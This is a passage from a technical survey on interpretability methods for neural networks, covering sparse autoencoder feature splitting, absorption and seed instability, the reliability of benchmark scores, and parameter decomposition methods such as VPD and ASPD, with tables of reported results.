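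Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and applies the usual sparsity only to the new part. On Gemma-2-2B's activations for web text, it had the same reconstruction error (0.139) as BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, but the two methods represented different things. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slow and fast changes over the text and measured how similar each method's latents were to them, with a maximum score of 1.

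| Latents | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal, predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predicted part also grouped a story's tokens by event, while standard latents grouped them mostly by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predicted part linked the words correctly, but standard latents linked them according to the misleading first reading.

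Standard latents can still contain information about context, because attention has already added context to the activations they encode. The new method computes its predicted part with its own attention over earlier tokens, so some of the smoothness, and perhaps some of the correct grouping, could come from the method rather than from Gemma. It also still assumes that the new parts are independent of each other, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

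### Useful latents from a wrong assumption

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a mismatch between a dictionary's assumptions and the network's geometry is not enough reason to reject the dictionary. If the dictionary reconstructs activations well, the activations' geometry must still be present in its latents taken together. However, it is hard to find which latents belong together.

The weekday circle supports this argument because Engels and colleagues found it with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents whose decoder directions were similar, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. The later experiments on the models' answers did not depend on the autoencoder's assumptions.

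Similarity of direction is not always a reliable way to group latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping them, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts, while two measures of which latents fire together worked best. Using one of these measures, they recovered known shapes without labels and found a possible new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The comparison covered only nine latents, and they call this kind of grouping a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

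Reconstruction is also never complete. The dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues studied accounted for more than 85% of the variance, but they could still miss some structure entirely.

A wrong assumption causes more trouble when researchers use latents to change a model's behaviour. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, adding the direction for Tuesday to an activation for Monday gives a point 1.8 units from the centre, where no day lies. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why changing single latents often works poorly. When they instead moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for the next, such as Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

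## How dictionary size and random seed change the units found

After choosing a design, such as ReLU or TopK, a researcher still has to choose how many latents the dictionary will have. Training also starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If sparse autoencoders found units that belong to the network, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones, and a different seed should change only the order of the latents. Experiments have found large departures from both expectations.

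### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which one dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII characters.

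In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific one does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent for the language model Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing everything in that latent except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

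A small example shows why a sparsity penalty rewards both. Suppose a network represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three perpendicular directions of length 1. A text about a dog produces pet + dog, a text about a cat produces pet + cat, and the two are equally common. The table shows how three dictionaries, whose directions also have length 1, represent a dog text.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Sum of activations | Squared error |
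|---|---|---|---|
| One: pet + ½ dog + ½ cat | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| Two: pet + dog, pet + cat | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Three: pet, dog, cat | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Going from one latent to two removes the error, but no latent now fires for both kinds of pet, which is an example of splitting. A third latent could represent "pet" again, but it would raise the sum of activations from 1.41 to 2 without improving accuracy, so the penalty discourages it.

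Now suppose that some texts are about pets in general and contain only the pet direction. The dictionary needs a latent for them, but the penalty is lowest if this latent fires only for those texts and the two combined latents handle dogs and cats. The latent would then look like a general pet detector but not fire for any text about dogs or cats, a failure called absorption.

Chanin and colleagues got the same result by training a small autoencoder with four latents on four artificial concepts. Each concept got its own latent when the concepts occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only together with another, the latent for the general concept did not activate whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as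 a detector, for example of deception, because the cases it misses can seem arbitrary.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, which are unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

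Their first method, stitching, separates new information in a larger dictionary from new versions of old information:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If their cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller dictionary.
4. Link the reconstruction latents to the similar latents in the smaller dictionary, and swap each linked group for its counterpart.

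Inserting a novel latent usually reduced the reconstruction error. Inserting a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. The swaps in the last step almost always reduced the number of active latents. By repeating these steps, Leask and colleagues turned the dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288.

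Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all the unmatched latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries miss some information altogether. The number of unmatched latents depends on the threshold for a close match, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. They used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma.

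Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in a smaller one, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. The extra latents add no new concepts, and the larger dictionary has no latent for "blue".

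### Breaking up the Einstein latent

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in a dictionary instead of the network's activations. The dictionary had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE rebuilt the direction of each one from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

One of the original latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from six meta-latents:

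| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

In a test on 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents therefore carry information about the original latent, but they are incomplete, since the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Some are also odd. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, includes a meta-latent for Californian cities.

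The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. This supports the idea that large dictionaries combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are basic. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier forum post, three of the same researchers wrote that they did not claim to have found the "true" atoms of neural computation, and that they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as divisible as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of the same size. A meta-latent is also not always at a lower level than a latent. "Albert Einstein" is more specific than "man" and may be the better unit for some purposes.

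### The same data with a different seed

Differences between dictionaries of different sizes might be acceptable if each size had one correct set of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed.

The latents of two dictionaries come in arbitrary orders, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it once on the directions the latents read and once on the directions they write. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

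Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents when each had 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% when each had 32,768 on the much smaller Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

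Overlap was higher for ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders, even when similar numbers of latents were active. It rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew or more latents could be active. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Their criterion was looser because it compared only the directions that latents write. But Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of matching method made little difference, so the autoencoder design and the smaller dictionaries probably explain more of the gap.

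Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, and called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also compared other designs on the same layer:

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
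|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

ReLU was the most stable design but reconstructed the activations least accurately. For TopK, more training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

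The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Removing them harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared under a different seed, but together they covered a similar region of activation space each time.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many sets of directions can describe such a region about equally well, so the seed determines which set training finds. They tested this on 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 with almost every seed, but recovered latents for the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The same thing may happen in GPT-2, though the evidence is weaker. The unstable latents there covered about 60% of the available dimensions,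 compared with 80% for the stable ones, but that is still a much larger region than a plane.

### Whether general latents come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that basic units exist. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, if every activation is a sum of a few basic concepts, a good dictionary with the right number of active latents recovers the most common concepts first. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. General latents lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

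In the pet example, a single latent for pet + dog works because every dog text contains the two directions in equal amounts. If the proportions varied, a dog text would need two active latents anyway, so the penalty would favour the combination less.

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the directions in the dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also found a general latent that disappeared in a larger dictionary and returned in an even larger one. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the most general latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other three groups. With 131,072, one latent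 fired on at least 93% of the words in every group.

Size may not be the main cause, because Peng and colleagues also allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries, from 32 per text up to 128. When they allowed the small dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size, which by this account may have forced the larger ones to combine concepts. However, in both studies of seeds, allowing more active latents made TopK dictionaries less reproducible.

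The 70% figure is also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Peng and colleagues matched latents from a small dictionary to those in larger ones, which offer more candidates, and they compared only the directions that latents write. They have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream.

### Several sizes in one dictionary

With Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, a researcher doesn't have to choose a single dictionary size. They are named after Russian nesting dolls because the first latents form a small dictionary, which is part of a larger one, and so on. Training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used a version with nested dictionaries of roughly 500, 1,500, 3,600, 7,700 and 16,000 latents.

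In the pet example, if the smallest nested dictionary had room for only one of these latents, that latent would have to fire for both dogs and cats. If it didn't fire for dogs, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct dog texts badly, even if a later latent could represent them. The design therefore discourages absorption of the most general concepts. But the researcher still chooses the nested sizes, and concepts that first appear in the same group can still absorb one another.

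Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the best one for the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a property of a text from a single latent varied between datasets. Their advice is sensible if a researcher has a good test for the task, but many researchers compare dictionaries by general benchmark scores.

### What benchmark scores assume about units

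SAEBench is the standard collection of such scores. Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary can score well long before its latents become reproducible. They compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with dictionaries trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and several other scores were close to those of the 500-million-token version after 25 to 50 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, only 2% of the latents matched that version after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

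In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who also worked on the absorption study, examined the benchmark scores. Two of them involve removing the latents most closely tied to a concept. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents for one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

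Chanin tested both scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. He trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents and added a perfect one for comparison. The perfect dictionary contained the exact directions and activations of the first 4,096 concepts, which were roughly the most common ones. At the usual setting, which removes ten latents, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation barely correlated with how closely a dictionary matched the true directions. When Chanin removed 500 latents from dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, both scores got worse as training went on.

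A researcher who chooses how many latents to remove is partly guessing how many latents a concept should occupy. Removing ten may be too few if the dictionary has split the concept into twenty, and too many if it has only one. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few latents, involves a similar guess. When Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank them in opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.4). Only seven of the 34 measures he tried showed differences between the versions that chance was unlikely to explain. Those differences were small, and four of the seven measures were of reconstruction.

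Chanin's perfect dictionary also depends on an assumption. It counts as perfect because he built the activations from separate directions and took the most common ones as the right answer for a dictionary of that size. This standard may not apply to a real network if the network stores some concepts as curves, such as a circle for the days of the week.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers should first say what a dictionary is for. They propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" to which an explanation can assign credit without dividing them further. From this they derive five criteria:

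- Each concept has only one latent.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active at a time.

The first three criteria require a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. This dictionary has a duplicate if the list has one entry for the letter L, but it matches the list exactly if there are two entries. A dictionary with one latent for both would then be wrong. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the evidence for whether a latent stands for one concept depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses.

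They also object to averaging scores over all latents equally, because a few latents account for much of the activation. In their test, a language model read a description of a latent and ranked three pieces of text by how strongly the latent would activate. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the rankings were entirely correct 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of the activation and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear for JumpReLU, but it means that an ordinary average slightly overstates the score of the latents that explanations rely on most.

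Zhang and Wang find duplicate latents by comparing the directions that the latents write. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired mainly on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times together. Their written directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang count such a pair as one concept that the dictionary has divided between two contexts, whereas a researcher who defined units by when they fire would count two.

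## Learning the units from the network's parameters

Parameter decomposition finds units in the weights that carry out a network's computations, whereas sparse autoencoders find them in the activations those computations produce. It is the most direct attempt so far to define units without relying on the architecture, because a unit can include weights from many neurons or heads, and the researcher does not choose which weights in advance.

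Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and they look for the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. If a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers, they would count those weights as one mechanism, because removing them would change the output only when the network uses that fact.

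### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

The basic units are rank-one matrices, which have the form *uvᵀ*. Such a matrix turns an input *x* into (*v·x*)*u*, so the output depends only on the input's component along *v* and always lies along *u*. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them.

A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into two pieces in different ways. One piece could copy the first number and the other the second. Or one piece could write the average of the two numbers in both places, and the other could add half their difference to the first place and subtract it from the second. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either split, but the inputs may. If only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero at a time, the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the second needs both.

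The method that Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses inputs to choose between such splits:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a leftover matrix that makes the sum exact. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so overlapping computations can each have their own.
2. At every token, have a second network read the model's activations and predict an importance *g* for each piece, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The leftover always has an importance of 0.
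3. Multiply each piece by a number between its *g* and 1. Fully important pieces stay intact, while unimportant ones can be present, absent or anything in between.
4. Run the model with these altered weights, using random multipliers in one run and the most damaging ones an optimiser can find in another.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network so that the output stays close to the original, while penalising high importances.

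### What each requirement prevents

Training pushes the pieces to meet four requirements: they sum to the network's weights, only a few of them matter on any given input, those few are enough to reproduce the network's output, and each piece is simple.

If the pieces did not have to sum to the original weights, they could form a different network that happens to give the same outputs. Without the penalty on importance, the network that rates importance could rate every piece as fully important on every input. No piece could then be removed, so the output would always be right, even if the weights were split arbitrarily.

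Sufficiency means that the important pieces give the right output whichever of the other pieces are present. Bushnaq and colleagues show why this has to hold for every combination by describing a spurious decomposition that is only a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. It has one made-up piece for each training example, which produces the right output by itself, and one more piece that makes them all sum to the network's weights. Only one piece matters on each input, and removing all the others leaves the output correct. A test of all combinations rules this decomposition out, because putting some of the other pieces back makes the output wrong.

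The same test detects pieces that cancel each other out. If A adds 1 to an output and B subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

Without a simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece. Limiting pieces to rank one prevents that, but a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated computations that the network never uses at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. They added a penalty that favors splitting such pieces because it grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. Over 1,000 tokens, a piece that matters on 500 adds 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,484, to the penalty. Splitting it into two pieces that each matter on 250 tokens reduces the total to about 3,986.

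### Random and adversarial removal

There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, so the method samples them. Random samples turned out to be too lenient a test. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random removals only, an optimiser could make the model's predictions worse than random guessing by altering only combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, but an adversary could remove the negative half and shift the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary reuse its choices on many texts, which steers it towards flaws that affect many inputs rather than noise in a single one.

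Earlier versions lacked several of these parts. In the attribution-based version by Braun and colleagues, every component spanned the whole network and so took as much memory as the network. The method used a gradient approximation to estimate each component's importance and kept the most important ones, but the researcher had to choose in advance how many to keep. It worked only on toy models and within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published in June 2025, introduced the rank-one pieces, the learned importances and the random partial removals. VPD added the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.

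### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model in which they found several heads sharing previous-token attention. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of the model's parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were active at each token.

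The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces present. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Pieces present | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
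| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The predictions were better with random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces than without them, so together those pieces still contribute something. The decomposition is also only partly robust to an adversary. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, and rose to 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they think much more robustness is achievable, though they say they don't know how much is necessary.

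When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, VPD lost less predictive accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer. When they also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared in the conditions the transcoders had trained for.

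Those conditions differ in whether each transcoder reads the original residual stream or one that already contains errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in prediction loss for transcoders that each replace one layer. Where it gives a single figure, that figure is the best result.

| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on a stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
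| Transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned what its layer does should work in both columns. These transcoders had apparently learned instead to compensate for one pattern of errors. VPD was never the best under matched conditions, but its results barely depended on the test. That consistency is better evidence that its pieces reflect the model's own calculations.

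To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD pieces did about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. VPD pieces did this well only when importances below 0.1 were ignored, and scored much lower otherwise.

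Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with "o". A standard fine-tuning method given 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on other text. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for them, so the result may not extend to other behaviours.

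### The capacity test

A larger sparse autoencoder dictionary usually splits broad latents into narrower ones. To see whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the main decomposition with runs that had half, two and four times as many pieces available. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. The figure of about 10,000 given above for the main decomposition comes from a different count, based on each piece's average importance. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same across the runs. In transcoders with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

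The removal requirement explains much of the difference. Suppose the copying matrix receives three inputs, each of length 1, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. With one piece for each coordinate, the first input needs one piece and the other two need both. With three specialised pieces, each copying one input exactly, every input would need only one. This solution would score better under a method that removed all the unimportant pieces together.

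But each specialised piece also responds at half strength to the other two inputs. For the input (1, 0), the right piece alone gives (1, 0). Adding the 60° piece gives about (1.25, 0.43), and adding the 120° piece too gives (1.5, 0). Both outputs are too large, and the first also points the wrong way, so VPD can't treat the extra pieces as unimportant.

In parameter decomposition, splitting one piece of the network's parameters into two identical halves would double the penalty. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains that the network would still need both halves, so each would have an importance of about 1. By contrast, if a sparse autoencoder had a penalty on squared activations, replacing one latent active at 1 with two active at ½ would cut the penalty from 1 to ½.

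That paper did report something like splitting when the penalty on importance was high. In a forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues later traced it to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances.

### What the method still assumes

VPD doesn't require a unit to be a neuron or a head, but it does require each piece to lie within one weight matrix and to have rank one. A computation that uses two directions, or both matrices of an MLP layer, needs several pieces. Joining them into a larger mechanism is a separate step, which merges groups of pieces when this shortens the overall description. The cost of a grouping is

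Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

where *sᵢ* is the number of tokens on which group *i* matters, *k* is the number of groups, and *rᵢ* is the number of pieces in the group. The researcher chooses α, and with it how readily pieces join. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two single pieces matter equally often. With α = 10, they merge if each matters on at least 60% of the tokens where the other does. With α = 60, the threshold is about 90%.

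Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because single pieces were usually easy to interpret. The merging step compares the importance of pieces only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, such as the query and key pieces of an induction head.

VPD also assumes that only a few pieces matter at a time. It can represent pieces that are almost always active, such as those for previous-token attention. But Bushnaq and colleagues say in the forum post that VPD would struggle to separate circuits that are always active together, or many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

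Researchers must also choose what replaces a piece they remove. Bushnaq and colleagues write that working with weights avoids the need for a baseline in activation space, but removing a piece still sets its contribution to zero. If a piece always supplies a constant that later layers need, it will count as important even where the part of its contribution that varies with the text doesn't matter. Much the same happened with the attention heads that researchers replaced with zeros.

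The importance network is a further complication. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the matrices under study. It also takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the one in question, which the language model has no access to at that point. The importance network only determines which pieces may vary, and the pieces still do the calculation. But a reader would have to work out separately why the pieces it marks as important matter at that token.

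Rank and frequency are only stand-ins for simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think these are the best measures. The pieces also interact non-linearly through the MLP neurons, and the current explanations do not describe these interactions.

### Larger models and weight pieces tied to activations

In the forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai disagree in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). In September 2026 they tested VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models and found that it did poorly on the two largest.

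Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) ties each weight piece to a concept in the model's activations. A sparse encoder reads the residual stream and activates about 32 latents per token. Each latent helps reconstruct the stream, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and also switches on one weight piece. The active pieces are trained to reproduce the output of the matrix under study, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

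The table shows how often a language model found the odd text out of five, where guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | VPD | VPD, ignoring importances below 0.1 | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues developed one of the methods they compared, and they used the same importance penalty for VPD on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues list that penalty among the settings that usually need the most tuning. But adjusting the penalty automatically didn't help VPD on the larger models. Decomposing a single matrix may also have put VPD at a disadvantage, because changes to one matrix in a deep model may barely affect the final output that VPD learns from. VPD may therefore still work at this scale, though nobody has shown this yet.

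ASPD can be applied to larger models partly because it drops two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces don't have to sum to the weights, and the decomposition doesn't have to hold up no matter which combination of pieces is removed. When Cao and colleagues added the removal requirement to a related transcoder, its score on GPT-2 fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the effects on VPD were mixed. They still expect the requirement to be useful because it discourages units from splitting. Without it, a larger ASPD decomposition may split its units as sparse autoencoders do.

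ASPD also brings back the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Cao and colleagues deleted the pieces most closely tied to a chosen concept and measured how far the effect was confined to that concept. On Qwen, ASPD did 6.7 times as well as deleting random pieces, and VPD did 0.9 times as well. This advantage may partly reflect ASPD's assumption, because they defined the concepts with a separate sparse autoencoder, which probably favours a method that learns its units in a similar way.

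### Whether a stable count identifies the units

The capacity test shows that VPD doesn't use extra pieces just because they are available, which is an improvement on transcoders. But the number it uses still depends on other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several functions. The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is therefore specific to this network and this set of penalties.

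The pieces can also differ between runs even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that units write in small and large decompositions. For single-layer transcoders, 57% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, a sign of splitting, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD pieces generally had low similarity between runs, so the lower figure may partly reflect pieces that had no match at all.

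Comparing runs that differed only in the random seed gives more direct evidence. For each unit, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar unit in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| Units | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
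| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |

Whole VPD pieces had a similarity of only 0.01 before training, so different runs do find something in common, but they are far from finding the same units. Grouping the pieces into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32. Ordinary transcoders split their latents as the dictionary grows but agree much better between seeds, so each method does better on one of the two tests.

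Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, since many sets of pieces may describe the network equally faithfully. They consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. In the copying matrix, if the inputs point in every direction, two pieces are enough at any capacity, but any two perpendicular directions work equally well, so each seed could produce a different pair.

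## Whether tests can show that the structure belongs to the network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value. When two decompositions of a network work equally well, the evidence does not identify the network's structure. Many of the structures that researchers look for in networks are not identifiable, so an explanation can pass a strict test that many incompatible explanations also pass.

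### Many explanations that pass the same test

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot reveal the separate factors behind them without further assumptions. Suppose two independent factors, *a* and *b*, each follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The combinations (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so nothing in the data shows which pair is the original. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this result to sparse autoencoders, which learn from unlabelled activations. Sparsity is the kind of further assumption the proof requires, but it helps only if the network's concepts are sparse.

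Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network by itself, with everything else removed. If a part always gave the right answer, they looked for ways to read each of its neurons as a logic gate.
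- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down a way to build XOR from simpler gates. They then looked for groups of neurons that held the intermediate results, and tested each match by swapping activations between inputs.

Méloux and colleagues' search from circuits found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. Their search from algorithms tried only two and found perfect matches for both, in 159 versions.

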